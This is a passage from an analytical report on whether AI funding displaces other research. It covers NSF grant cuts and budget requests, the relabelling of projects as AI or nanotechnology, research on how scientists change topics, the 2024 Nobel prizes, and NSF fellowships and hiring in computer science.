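| Field | Change in number of grants |
|---|---|
| Astronomy | down by half |
| Materials research | down by more than 40% |
| Chemistry | down by more than 30% |
| Mathematics | down by more than 30% |
| Physics | down by about 13% |

AI's influence is hard to find in this pattern. NSF has not said that it cut mathematics because it expects machines to take over theorem-proving, and astronomy lost more than mathematics did. Materials research lost almost as much as astronomy, although advanced materials are one of the administration's priorities. Physics did better only in the number of grants. Marcel Agüeros, president of the American Astronomical Society, pointed out that total funding for physics had fallen further, so the average grant was smaller.

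NSF spokesman Michael England offered two explanations in Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026). He said that a lapse in federal funding in the autumn of 2025 had delayed awards, and that NSF was now concentrating on longer, larger awards.

Larger awards can explain only a small part of the fall in the number of grants. By mid-September NSF had made 28 per cent fewer grants than a year earlier, but it had also committed 22 per cent less money, $6.3 billion compared with $8.1 billion. Larger awards explain none of the fall in physics, where the average grant shrank.

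The delay is more plausible, because NSF can spend its 2026 money until September 2027, so some of the missing grants may arrive late. But NSF has traditionally committed each year's money within the year, and a late grant doesn't help a laboratory that has already let its postdoctoral researchers go. Republicans on the House Science Committee said in June that NSF's total spending was "very commensurate" with previous years, but by September it clearly wasn't. When members asked Kratsios about the nearly $1 billion in delayed grants, he said that he did not know the details and that NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funded.

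NSF also denies that it has turned away from basic science. On 17 August it invited applications for more than $1.5 billion of foundational research, separate from the $1.5 billion for X-Labs. It encouraged researchers to ask for up to five years of support, and Stone promised that they could follow their curiosity without regard to practical use. The commitment is substantial, at about a fifth of the annual research account.

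But the calls NSF issued that month also show how many grants it expects to make. Zhang found that it plans to make over 30 per cent fewer grants in 2027 in every field of mathematics and the physical sciences except physics, where it plans 10 per cent fewer. These plans depend on what Congress appropriates. Longer awards make the problem worse for newcomers, as they did at the National Institutes of Health in the late 1980s.

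The August calls also favour AI without reserving any money for it. NSF said it would particularly emphasise research that challenges accepted ideas, connects disciplines, or uses AI, advanced computing or automation. AI's share could therefore grow through reviewers' decisions, as it could in Britain's curiosity-driven bucket.

### Computing lost money too

NSF's computing directorate, which supports much of the university research on AI methods, is one of the six directorates that lost money between 2024 and 2026. It should have gained if NSF were simply moving money from other subjects to AI. NSF may have moved some AI work from computing to the technology directorate, and the administration may care more about scientists using AI than about universities building it. Either would make the loss in computing compatible with enthusiasm for AI, but neither suggests that AI researchers received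 a large increase in funding.

The administration was no more consistent in how it treated equipment. In 2025 it blocked $234 million that Congress had provided for NSF construction, including an AI research facility in Texas, according to EHN's *Trump blocks funding for science agencies, risking AI and weather research*. Physics Today's *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* reports that the stated reason was unrelated to the facility's merits and was that Congress had wrongly classified the money as emergency spending.

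The budget request for 2027 would cut AI funding as well. The administration asked for $4 billion for NSF, less than half the agency's current budget. The table compares the request with 2025. AI, quantum science and biotechnology are themes that span the directorates, so the rows overlap.

| Part of NSF | Proposed cut |
|---|---|
| AI | 32% |
| Quantum information science | 37% |
| Biotechnology | 40% |
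| Technology directorate | 43% |
| Whole agency | 56% |
| Computing directorate | 63% |
| Mathematics and physical sciences directorate | 67% |
| Biology directorate | 72% |
| Engineering directorate | 75% |
| Social sciences directorate | abolished |

The government would cut AI research by a third, so it is not cutting other subjects to increase AI funding. AI would still do better than anything else in the table. It would receive $655 million, and its share of NSF's budget would rise from about 11 to about 17 per cent. If AI had taken the same 56 per cent cut as the whole agency, it would have received about $420 million. Partially protecting AI would therefore cost the remaining fields about $235 million, while the general cut would cost them billions.

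Congress may well refuse the budget request. It rejected an almost identical one for 2026, and according to Widder, the appropriations committees have defended NSF more reliably than anyone else in Washington. NSF expects that the requested budget would let it fund only 7 per cent of competitive proposals, down from 18 per cent.

### Politics, staff and delay

Many of the cuts were openly political. In April 2025 NSF announced that it was ending awards that did not fit its priorities, including research on diversity and misinformation. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, initiated terminations across the agency, and that the White House also flagged awards to cut. According to a Brennan Center analysis using Grant Witness data,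 the government cut or froze more than $3 billion in approved NSF and National Institutes of Health grants in 2025.

Climate research and the social sciences were particular targets. The 2026 request would have cut NSF's part of the national programme on global environmental change by 97 per cent, and the 2027 request does not mention the programme. NSF's leaders have told staff that they will dissolve the social sciences directorate. The 2027 request would keep the directorate's grants that "align with administration priorities", such as some in cognitive science. The administration already disliked these subjects, so enthusiasm for AI is an unlikely explanation for the cuts to them.

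Politics explains the losses in the social sciences and much of the geosciences better than those in astronomy or materials research, where few projects are politically contentious. Astronomy and materials research suffered more because NSF held back money from nearly everyone and the agency was in disorder. NSF has lost roughly a third of its staff since January 2025, and in April 2026 President Trump dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees it. Some units did not learn their 2026 budgets until mid-June, five months after Congress had approved the money, and programme managers hesitated to recommend grants until they knew what they could spend. Garisto (2026), in *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities*, reported that NSF might also be limiting awards to certain universities, for unclear reasons.

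Quinn found that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality had also fallen far behind on grants in 2026, although neither runs X-Labs. The National Institutes of Health, by contrast, was on track to match its 2025 spending. Since the first two agencies fell behind without NSF's new programmes, some of NSF's shortfall would probably have occurred anyway.

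AI therefore probably accounts for a small part of the older directorates' losses so far. The main uncertainty is the money for the Grand Research Challenges, which is large enough to change that judgement once NSF names the topics and makes the awards.

### The limit that Congress set

Congress had tried to prevent losses on this scale. In the report accompanying the 2026 appropriation, it told NSF to spread money equitably and to cut no directorate by more than 5 per cent from its 2024 level. By Widder's figures, all six of the older directorates have been cut by more than that.

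The six directorates had about $5.4 billion between them in 2024, so NSF could have cut them by about $270 million without exceeding the limit. That would have paid for nearly all of the technology directorate's growth. NSF exceeded the limit by almost $600 million, which is more than that growth can explain.

Instructions in such a report do not normally have the force of law. Agencies usually follow them because the same committees will decide their next budget, but an administration that is asking to cut that budget by more than half has little reason to fear this. Outsiders could not object in time either, because the head of the unit that lost 30 per cent told programme managers to withdraw recommended awards and not to "communicate anything to PIs" (principal investigators, who lead research projects). The National Science Board might have objected, but its members had lost their posts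 two months earlier.

A limit on directorates also does not protect the programmes inside them. Sources told *Science* that each of the three core research programmes in the geosciences had lost 60 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the directorate excluding polar research. A directorate can also receive its full budget on paper while NSF delays the grants. To protect a small field, Congress would have to write the limit into law, apply it to individual programmes, and measure it by the money NSF has awarded by the end of the year.

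## How researchers respond: relabelling and changing topic

When a funder announces money for AI, the effect on research depends on how researchers respond. A chemist can ignore the call, describe her existing work in AI terms, work on AI until the grant ends, or leave chemistry permanently. These choices affect chemistry very differently, and readers often cannot tell from the funder's published figures which one researchers made.

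| Response | Effect on the older field | Effect on the statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel existing work | The work continues, perhaps with more money | AI seems to grow and the older field seems to shrink |
| Move until the grant ends | The field loses a few years of someone's work | AI grows, but some of the growth later reverses |
| Move for good | The field loses a researcher and the students she would have trained | The figures change by the right amount |
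| Decline | The field keeps the researcher, who competes for whatever money is left | AI funding grows faster than the number of people in AI |

Suppose the number of AI projects in chemistry rises from 100 to 200. Of the 100 new projects, 60 are relabelled chemistry projects, 30 come from chemists who are working on AI temporarily, and 10 come from chemists who have left the field for good. Chemistry has then lost 40 projects for now and 10 in the long run. The funder would report the same rise if all 100 came from chemists who had left for good.

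### The nanotechnology label

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000 to support research on structures up to about 100 billionths of a metre across. Federal spending on nanotechnology was officially $270 million in 2000, $464 million in 2001 and about $1.9 billion in 2010. The initiative had no budget until 2001, and agencies calculated the 2000 figure by adding up their spending on existing research that qualified as nanotechnology.

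A lot of existing research qualified as nanotechnology. Chemists had always worked with molecules, most of which are smaller than the size limit for the field, and materials scientists had studied fine particles and thin films for decades. Both could apply for nanotechnology grants without changing their laboratories much.

In 2004 Joachim Schummer, a philosopher of chemistry, examined more than 600 papers from nanotechnology journals. He found several largely separate disciplines that shared little more than the prefix "nano". One would expect this if chemists, physicists and engineers had carried on with their own work under a common name, but it does not prove that they did, because a new subject may also start as scattered work in older departments. The initiative also paid for shared laboratories and instruments, which let some researchers do work they could not do before.

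Management researchers Nina Granqvist, Stine Grodal and Jennifer Woolley reported in 2013 that some executives claimed the nanotechnology label for their firms, some avoided it, and others kept their connection with it vague. An investor's count of nanotechnology companies therefore partly reflected how firms chose to market themselves.

Relabelling was fairly harmless to the older fields, because a materials scientist with a nanotechnology grant was usually still doing materials science. If anyone lost out, it was colleagues whose work could not plausibly be called nanotechnology.

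### When a label becomes a liability

Researchers also drop words that might cost them funding. In 2003, after members of Congress challenged grants for research on sexual behaviour, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reviewed more than 250 grants and cancelled none. Even so, investigators reported removing the names of the groups they studied from later project summaries.

*Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) examined a similar episode in 2025, when NIH reviewed its awards and many summaries lost the names of minority populations. These removals can lower official totals for minority health research even if the same scientists continue the same studies. In records for fiscal year 2026, only 3 of 200 projects whose summaries had lost a name used it again, while 444 of 496 projects with unchanged summaries still used it.

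Researchers can change their wording even when no grant depends on it. *Science under Threat?* (2026) studied economists after the US government discouraged certain words in grant documents and agency communications. Economists at universities that depended more on federal money began to use those words less in their working papers, which the restrictions did not cover. They did so even in papers that acknowledged no federal funding. They may have been censoring themselves, or guessing what their universities wanted.

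To separate wording from subject, the study used a language model to classify abstracts by topic without telling it which words the government had targeted. Measuring the growth of AI research requires a similar method, because applicants now have reasons to add the word "AI".

### AI's share of American medical grants

The largest recent count, *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), used a language model instead of simple keyword searches to identify AI projects among 58,746 projects that NIH funded in fiscal year 2025. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each project's title, abstract and index terms. They told it to select only projects in which AI played a substantive part, excluding ordinary statistics and computing. The model selected 9,363 projects, or 15.9 per cent, and then sorted them by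 purpose, disease and type of data.

Most of this work applies AI to medicine, so the money stays in the field. The most common purposes were discovery, such as looking for new drugs, and predicting patients' risks.

The count still depends on how applicants described their work. If a statistician calls a familiar kind of analysis machine learning and writes two paragraphs about it, the classifier cannot check that description against the work itself. The 15.9 per cent may therefore include some relabelling and miss projects whose summaries barely mention the AI they use.

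AI projects received $675,129 on average, 13.4 per cent more than the $595,135 for other projects. On these averages, AI projects had about 18 per cent of the money. Nananukul and Kejriwal call the difference a funding premium, but they compared raw averages across NIH grants that range from a student's fellowship to a research centre with dozens of staff. The difference may therefore reflect the types of grant AI projects receive, rather than NIH paying extra for AI.

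Suppose that ordinary grants average $500,000 and centre grants $2 million, whether or not they involve AI. If centres make up 5 per cent of non-AI projects and 10 per cent of AI projects, the average grant is $575,000 for non-AI projects and $650,000 for AI projects. AI projects then get 13 per cent more on average, even though funders have paid nothing extra for the AI label.

The breakdown by purpose also supports this. The most expensive AI projects were the 2,301 that combined large datasets, which averaged $815,884. Some of this work, such as combining medical records from many hospitals, is expensive with or without AI. Without these projects, the AI average falls to about $629,000, less than 6 per cent above the other projects.

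Any reward for using the AI label would be more likely to affect which applications succeed, but these data include only successful ones. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite earlier research which found that applications with more promotional language succeeded more often. That makes a reward for mentioning AI plausible, but establishing it would require comparing successful and rejected applications.

### What it costs to change direction

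Researchers can easily describe their work in new words, but moving to a new subject may require different equipment, years of reading and working with colleagues who don't yet know them. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used NIH's requests for applications, a form of directed funding, to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to make such a move.

Myers matched about 140,000 scientists with these calls, creating 20.2 million scientist-call pairs. Scientists applied in only about one in 1,800 of these pairs, which is unsurprising because most calls are unrelated to most scientists' work.

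To measure how far a call was from a scientist's past work, he compared the call with her publications, using a method that the National Library of Medicine developed to suggest related articles. The similarity of documents a and b is a sum over all topics:

similarity(a, b) = Σ (weight of the topic in a × weight of the topic in b)

A topic gets more weight if it appears often in a document but rarely in others. Two documents that both discuss biofilms therefore score higher than two that both mention DNA.

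In Myers's model, the chance that a scientist applies depends on how similar the call is to her work, the money available, how much competition she expects, and other features of the call and the scientist. Myers could then calculate how much extra money would make a distant call as attractive as a closer one.

The effect of competition was hard to estimate because scientists decide according to how many rivals they expect, but the records show only how many applied. An attractive call also draws in a scientist and her rivals together, so a crowded competition can look like a cause of interest when it is a result. Myers therefore predicted each rival's chance of applying, partly from how close the rival's work was to the call, and added up the predictions. In one version of the model that ignored competition, a typical increase in similarity had about seven times the effect of a typical increase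 in money. Including expected competition reduced this to about four times.

His main estimate is that a scientist needs four times as much expected funding to accept a change of one standard deviation in similarity. In practice, this is a small change. For a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. An abstract of an earlier version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the amount at an extra $1 million a year.

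Most of the researchers who respond to a call already work on something close to its topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to the call's topic had about 100 times as much effect on whether a researcher applied as being at the 80th percentile. If AI follows this pattern, a new AI programme will mostly fund researchers who already use AI. Researchers in distant fields will not apply, and any harm to them will come through smaller budgets for the work they continue to do.

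Scientists may want less extra money to move into AI, though. NIH staff told Myers that they often used these calls to fill gaps in subjects where the agency had no active grants. Scientists may have avoided some of those subjects for good reasons, and would have wanted extra money to enter them. Many scientists already want to use AI, and they can run a ready-made model on their own data without giving up their subject, which is a much smaller change than the virologist's. A physicist who wants to build new models would have to make a larger change.

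Another possible explanation for larger AI awards is that some of the extra money compensates researchers for changing direction. NIH's targeted grants were about 9 per cent larger in their first year than open grants in the same research area at the same time, and Myers interpreted such a difference as compensation of this kind. The extra money is not necessarily wasted, because he found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, and that benefit may outweigh the additional cost.

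Losing funding can also lead researchers to change topics. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) followed American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China. As relations between the two countries worsened, these scientists had more trouble getting grants and became more likely to change topics. Those who changed lost less funding than those who didn't. This may be because scientists with better prospects found it easier to change, but the result still gives researchers in a shrinking field some reason to try.

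### How long the moves last

Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British grant holders in physics, engineering and bioscience. They matched researchers on directed grants with similar researchers on investigator-led ones, then compared each person's publications before, during and after the grant. Those on directed grants changed direction more. After the grants ended, both groups tended to move back towards their original interests.

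An established field can therefore get back many of the researchers who move to a fashionable one, but it still loses the work they would have done in the meantime. If 50 botanists each spend half their time on AI for four years, botany loses 100 person-years of work, even if all 50 then return to it full time.

Swedish evidence suggests that a targeted funding call also influences the applicants it rejects. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) compared scientists who applied to targeted calls, both funded and rejected, with similar scientists who did not apply. The funded and rejected applicants moved towards the call's topic at about the same rate.

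An earlier version of the study, Mancuso and Broström's *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), covered 21 calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018. Over the five years after a call, applicants' publications became more similar to it than non-applicants' did, by about 12 per cent of a standard deviation. The figure for rejected applicants alone was almost identical. Winning made no detectable difference, though young male winners tended to move away from the topic.

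Mancuso and Broström think that writing a proposal gives people ideas and contacts that they keep using, with other money if necessary. They also admit that applicants may have been moving towards the topic anyway. They found no sign that applicants were doing so faster than other researchers before the call, but they could have missed such a trend in unpublished work.

If these findings are right, the number of grants understates how much an AI programme influences what researchers study. A programme that funds one applicant in ten may also change the topics of some of the other nine, who then look for money elsewhere. But the average shift was small, and most of an applicant's work would have stayed much the same.

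The Swedish applicants' shift levelled off after about three years, with no visible return to their earlier topics, which seems to conflict with the British result. Five years may be too short to see people return after a long grant. The comparisons also differ, since the British study followed only people who had won funding, while the Swedish one compared applicants with people who had not applied.

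RoRI, an institute that studies research policy, found even less movement in *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* It looked at targeted programmes in Norway and Switzerland and found no clear evidence that their grant holders changed topics more than people with open grants. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant were closer to its subject, but the same researchers' other papers had changed much less. A funder that looks only at papers acknowledging its grants will therefore overestimate how much researchers have changed topic.

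### Computing credits and private money

Companies can influence research without giving grants. Several offer scientists credits to use their computers or AI models. Critics worry that these gifts draw researchers into AI on the companies' terms.

Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, tested part of this worry on 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that each cited at least one of 590 large AI models. They used one language model to sort the papers by whether they only mentioned an AI model, used one unchanged, or modified or built on one, and another to extract the funders from the acknowledgements.

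Papers with credits were no more likely than comparable papers to use or modify a model. They were 3.8 percentage points less likely to rely on a model whose weights anyone can download, and more likely to use one available only through a company's service. Credits seem to affect which AI a scientist uses more than whether she uses AI. If so, they would make research less open, since other scientists can't inspect or rerun a closed model, but would contribute little to displacement.

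The sample cannot settle the second point, because every paper in it already cited an AI model. It would include a botanist whom free credits persuaded to try AI but not one who never considered it, so the comparison may miss the effect of credits in drawing researchers to AI. Still, only 940 papers acknowledged credits, or 1.6 per cent of those with identified funding, and the share was falling. OpenAI's offer of free access to 100,000 scientists could make credits far more important than they were in these data.

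Ordinary grants were associated with more active use of AI. Compared with papers that named no funder, papers with only public funding were 5.8 percentage points more likely to use an existing model unchanged and 4.7 points more likely to build on one. For papers with only private funding, the figures were 2.9 and 6.3 points. These associations don't establish that funding caused the difference, because scientists who already planned to build on a model may have sought private funding that suited the project.

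"Private" here includes both companies and charitable foundations, such as Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation. A foundation can change its priorities without asking a legislature, so it could turn to AI faster than a research council. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* found that Danish research money had become more concentrated on particular people and topics, partly because private funding had grown. However, only 2.6 per cent of the papers in Trišović and Sivaloganathan's sample had solely private funding, so public agencies still have much more influence over how scientists use AI.

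### The pivot penalty

People who move far from their subject tend to produce work that others use less. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured this in 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015, and in 1.7 million American patents. They compared the journals that a new paper cited with the journals that its author had cited before:

pivot = 1 − cosine similarity of the two lists

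The pivot is 0 if a scientist's new paper cites the same journals as before in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them. If she has always divided her citations equally between two journals and her new paper cites only one of them, the pivot is about 0.29.

The further researchers moved from their previous work, the fewer citations their papers received. According to Nature Asia, larger moves also made papers harder to publish and less likely to be among the 5 per cent most cited. Hill and colleagues found this penalty across fields, career stages and funding contexts, and concluded that adapting to new opportunities was becoming harder.

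*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes were less likely to be admitted if they were changing discipline. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline removed about three-quarters of this disadvantage. Those who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely than other students to graduate, and no more likely to write exceptional papers.

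Citations are an imperfect measure of value, and a newcomer's paper may get few of them because nobody in the field knows her. But if the lower impact reflects weaker work, pulling researchers into AI moves them from fields they were good at to one where they are, for a while, less good. A funder that judged the move by the average productivity of existing AI researchers would expect too much.

Other studies disagree about whether changing topic is bad for a career. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (Alnor, 2026) reviews several of them. Physicists who changed direction more between the early and late parts of their careers saw larger gains in citations. Biomedical researchers did best when they concentrated on a few subjects at a time but changed those subjects over the years. Together with the pivot penalty, these findings suggest that researchers gain little from working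 briefly in a distant subject, and more from staying long enough to learn it. If so, short grants for AI would be a poor way to bring in researchers from other fields.

In Alnor's study of nearly a million biomedical papers, a team's past experience with a topic predicted high citations much better than how narrowly its members had specialised. A biologist may therefore be able to move into AI research by working with an experienced machine-learning researcher rather than becoming one.

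Staying with the same topic also carries risks. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) followed researchers at two leading machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, during the rise of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Researchers who kept closest to their earlier topics lost impact. The loss was almost the same when the study compared papers only with others on the same topic, so the popularity of deep learning does not fully explain it.

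These researchers already worked in machine learning, so they could take up deep learning without leaving their discipline. A historian or an ecologist who switched to building neural networks would be moving much further from their field, and the pivot penalty is a better guide to how they would fare. Fields such as protein structure are harder to judge because AI has become an ordinary method in them. A biologist who ignores it may lose more than one who spends a year learning it.

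### The rush into COVID-19 research

The largest sudden change of topic in recent science came in 2020. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2021) found in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science* that researchers in every field moved far from their previous topics to work on COVID-19. Within three months, they had written five times as many papers about it as scientists had written about H1N1 swine flu.

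COVID-19 papers attracted many citations because so many people needed the information, but they had less impact the further their authors had moved from their previous research. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* warned that many COVID-19 authors may have lacked the right background, and that haste could have made the results less reliable. It called the spread of the subject through research "covidization". High demand can therefore make a newcomer's paper popular without making up for the newcomer's inexperience, and an AI boom could have the same effect.

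Research on other diseases declined during the COVID-19 pandemic. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research* compared topics related to COVID-19 with unrelated ones before and after the outbreak. Publications on unrelated topics in the life sciences fell by 10 to 12 per cent, and publications from clinical trials fell by about a quarter. Top clinical journals also published fewer articles on other subjects as they published more on COVID-19.

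Researchers' choices explain only part of this decline. Laboratories closed, and 1,200 clinical trials had stopped by July 2020, many of them because hospitals could not safely see volunteers. Journals also sped up COVID-19 papers, which may have delayed others. Unrelated research would have declined somewhat even if no scientist had changed topic, so 10 to 12 per cent is too high an estimate of the decline caused by the rush to study COVID-19.

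The rush into COVID-19 research was a sensible response to an emergency, and it helped produce vaccines in record time. A fall in other research does not by itself show that scientists chose badly, although cancer patients whose trials stopped still lost out.

AI is spreading more slowly than COVID-19 research did, and laboratories have stayed open. Oncologists who turned to COVID-19 in 2020 usually put some cancer research aside, but those who take up AI usually go on studying cancer. In 2025, 1,814 of the NIH's AI projects were about cancer. If AI displaces anything, it will probably be older methods of studying cancer.

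## Prestige, fellowships and hiring

An AI grant ends after a few years, and many of the researchers who held one then return to their old subjects, but a permanent university post can last 30 years. Its holder teaches undergraduates, trains doctoral students and votes on future hires, so the specialists universities hire in 2026 will still affect their fields in the 2050s.

Suppose a department has 30 professors and each stays for 30 years, so about one leaves each year. If the department gives every vacancy to AI for five years, AI specialists will hold a sixth of its posts. Most of them will still be there 20 years later, even if the department loses interest in AI in the sixth year. The specialisms that lost a professor will also have trained fewer doctoral students, so the department will have fewer candidates to hire if it later wants to rebuild those specialisms.

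Nobody knows which subjects will matter in the long term, so hiring committees rely partly on signs of prestige, such as prizes, fellowships and what rival departments are doing.

### The Nobel Prizes of 2024

In October 2024, two Nobel committees honoured AI on consecutive days. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the physics prize for their work on artificial neural networks. David Baker won half of the chemistry prize for designing proteins by computer. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the other half for AlphaFold, which was trained on protein structures determined by experiment over decades.

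Many physicists asked what neural networks had to do with physics. Hopfield's network of 1982 stores memories as patterns of units, each of which is either +1 or −1. Every pattern has an energy:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Here sᵢ is the state of unit i, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j. The network flips one unit at a time whenever that lowers the energy, until it settles into a stored pattern, so it can recover a whole memory from a damaged one. Physicists use the same formula for magnetic atoms that influence one another to point up or down. Hinton and his colleagues then built a network that flips its units partly at random, following a law from the physics of heat.

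Jonathan Pritchard, an astrophysicist at Imperial College London, found it hard to see the prizewinning work as a physics discovery and guessed that the Nobel had "got hit by AI hype". The physicist Matt Strassler replied that the work belonged to physics as well as to mathematics, computing and neuroscience. Hinton told The New York Times that the work would have better suited a Nobel Prize in computer science, if one existed. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, complained instead that the committee had overlooked earlier inventors such as Shun-ichi Amari, who described a similar network in 1972.

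The critics had a reasonable point about the physics. Today's AI models learn mainly by backpropagation, a way of tracing errors back through a network, and this method draws little on the physics of magnets. The committee could more easily defend Hopfield's network as physics than credit that physics with the success of modern AI.

The chemistry prize is much weaker evidence that AI's popularity influences awards, since biologists were already using AlphaFold's predictions every day. Baker had designed a protein with a new shape in 2003, before deep learning took off.

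Because there is only one Nobel Prize in Physics a year, honouring neural networks in 2024 meant passing over some other discovery. But in 2025 the physics prize went to experiments on quantum effects in electrical circuits, and the chemistry prize went to the inventors of porous crystals that can trap gases.

### What prizes do to topics

A prize could attract scientists to a topic or lead them to think its best work has already been done. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020), in *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, tested this with 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each winner to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, for a total of 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines.

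They then compared each prizewinning topic with five others from the same discipline that had won nothing. For ten years before the prize, the matched topics had to show the same yearly pattern on six measures, including papers, citations and the arrival of new scientists. Jin and colleagues measured the gap that opened afterwards as

Δ = log(prizewinning topic) − log(average of its matched topics)

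A Δ of 0.335 for papers, for example, means that the prizewinning topic produces about 40 per cent more papers than its matches (e^0.335 − 1 ≈ 0.40). The gap appeared in the year after the prize and was still growing ten years later.

| Measure | Prizewinning topics compared with matched topics after ten years |
|---|---|
| Papers | +40% |
| Citations | +33% |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | +25% |
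| Scientists who keep publishing on the topic | +55% |
| Scientists new to the topic | +37% |
| Star scientists from the whole discipline | +47% |

A star here is a scientist among the most cited 5 per cent in the discipline. Of the newcomers, 46 per cent were publishing their first paper. These beginners matter especially in the long run, because many of them will build a career on the topic they start with.

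Money does not seem to explain the growth. Jin and colleagues looked separately at 2,853 prizewinning topics that had NIH support. Before the prize, these topics received the same NIH funding as their matches or slightly less, and their funding did not rise afterwards. The test covers only one American funder, so companies or foundations may have paid for some of the growth. Still, it suggests that scientists can crowd into a topic without any change in its recorded funding.

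The prizes may not have caused the crowding, and the study presents its results as associations. A good committee may recognise that a topic is about to grow quickly because of something its past growth does not reflect, such as a new instrument. About 40 per cent of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow the topics they were matched with.

The percentages also do not measure what other topics lost. If two topics each produce 100 papers a year, one can end up 40 per cent ahead by rising to 140, or by rising to 120 while the other falls to 86. Jin and colleagues found no unusual growth in the matched topics after the prize year. But the star scientists who moved must have had less time for other work, and their old topics may not be among the matched ones.

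It is hard to say how far these results apply to the AI prizes. Topics grew more after prizes that came with money, belonged to a single discipline or rewarded recent work. The Nobel Prizes have the first two features, but the physics prize rewarded work from the 1980s, while AlphaFold 2, recognised by the chemistry prize, was only four years old. AI was also growing so fast by 2024 that five matching topics would be difficult to find. The prizes probably mattered more within physics and chemistry, where they gave departments a respectable reason to hire people who work on AI.

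### Fellowships for American doctoral students

NSF influences who enters research through its Graduate Research Fellowships, which it has awarded since 1952. A fellow receives tuition and $37,000 a year for three years. The fellowship supports a promising student rather than a particular project, so a preference for AI in selecting fellows affects people as they choose a field.

NSF planned to award 2,300 fellowships in 2025 but announced only 1,000 in April and another 500 in June. Scientific American's *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move* reports that most of the 500 added in June were in government priorities such as AI and quantum science. In April 2026, NSF made a record 2,599 awards. The 2025 figures for AI and quantum science below are calculated from the article's percentage increases.

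| Field | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 406 (27%) | 914 (35%) | +125% |
| Biology | 214 (14%) | 486 (19%) | +127% |
| AI and machine learning | 88 (6%) | 103 (4%) | +17% |
| Quantum science | 38 (3%) | 53 (2%) | +39% |
| All fields, including others | 1,500 | 2,599 | +73% |

AI and quantum science both gained awards in 2026, but their shares of the total fell because awards to students in most other fields grew faster. Engineering gained the most, though the article calls AI and quantum science big winners.

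The stronger evidence of favouritism comes from *Selection Bias for Fields of Study in NSF’s 2025 GRFP Awards*, an analysis by Susan Brennan and Gisèle Muller-Parker, who used to help run the programme. Before 2025, the number of fellows in each field mainly followed the number of applicants. In June 2025, the life sciences received none of the 500 extra awards, although they had the most applicants.

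Biology's 214 awards must therefore have come in April, when they made up 21 per cent of the total. This was at the bottom of biology's range over the previous decade, 21 to 27 per cent. If NSF had divided the June awards in the same proportions, biology would have received another 107. If it had also made all 2,300 planned awards, biology would have received about 490. Biology therefore received about 170 fewer awards because NSF made fewer than planned, and 107 fewer because it was excluded from the June round.

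Not all of those 107 went to AI. Even if every fellowship listed under AI or quantum science in 2025 had been awarded in June, those fields would account for only 126 of the 500. Some of the others may have gone to nearby subjects such as robotics, but many must have gone to students in other parts of engineering and the physical sciences.

The shortage had a cause unrelated to AI. Grant Witness (2026) found that NSF had started to set aside money for all three years of a fellowship at once, which raised its commitment per new fellow from about $112,000 in 2024 to about $258,000 in 2025. Total commitments rose to $387 million, the most in four years, while the number of new fellows fell by a quarter. Grant Witness expected the practice to continue and forecast about 1,100 awards for 2026, but NSF made 2,599. At $258,000 each, those awards would have needed about $670 million, and Congress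 had provided $285 million, so NSF must have changed how it paid for them or found money elsewhere.

An official preference for AI also does not necessarily change who wins fellowships. NSF first emphasised AI and quantum science in its call for fellowship applications in 2020. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that, after protests over the change, NSF promised to keep encouraging every discipline and not to change its review process. Biology's share of the fellowships then stayed in its usual range until 2025.

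Biology has not fully recovered. Even the lowest share in its old range would have given it about 546 of the 2026 awards, 60 more than it received. NSF also returned at least 65 applications that year without reviewing them. Grant Witness examined 50 such applications and found that most were for research in the life sciences. Some of these were almost identical to proposals that had earned honourable mentions a year earlier. NSF says that the number of returned applications has not changed much.

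Zhang (2026), in *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year*, reports that NSF expects the number of awards to fall again in 2027, to 1,500, and will no longer accept proposals in science education. Muller-Parker warned that the low estimate might put off applicants. Students choosing a doctoral programme this winter will have to decide before they know whether the number will rise again.

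### Advertisements for computer scientists

Computer science has unusually good records of hiring. Craig Wills of Worcester Polytechnic Institute has counted its advertisements for tenure-track posts, which can become permanent, for more than a decade. His *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* for 2023 found close to 1,000 posts at 437 institutions (Wills, 2022). A year later, his report of the same title found 865, 21 per cent of them in AI, data mining or machine learning (Wills, 2024).

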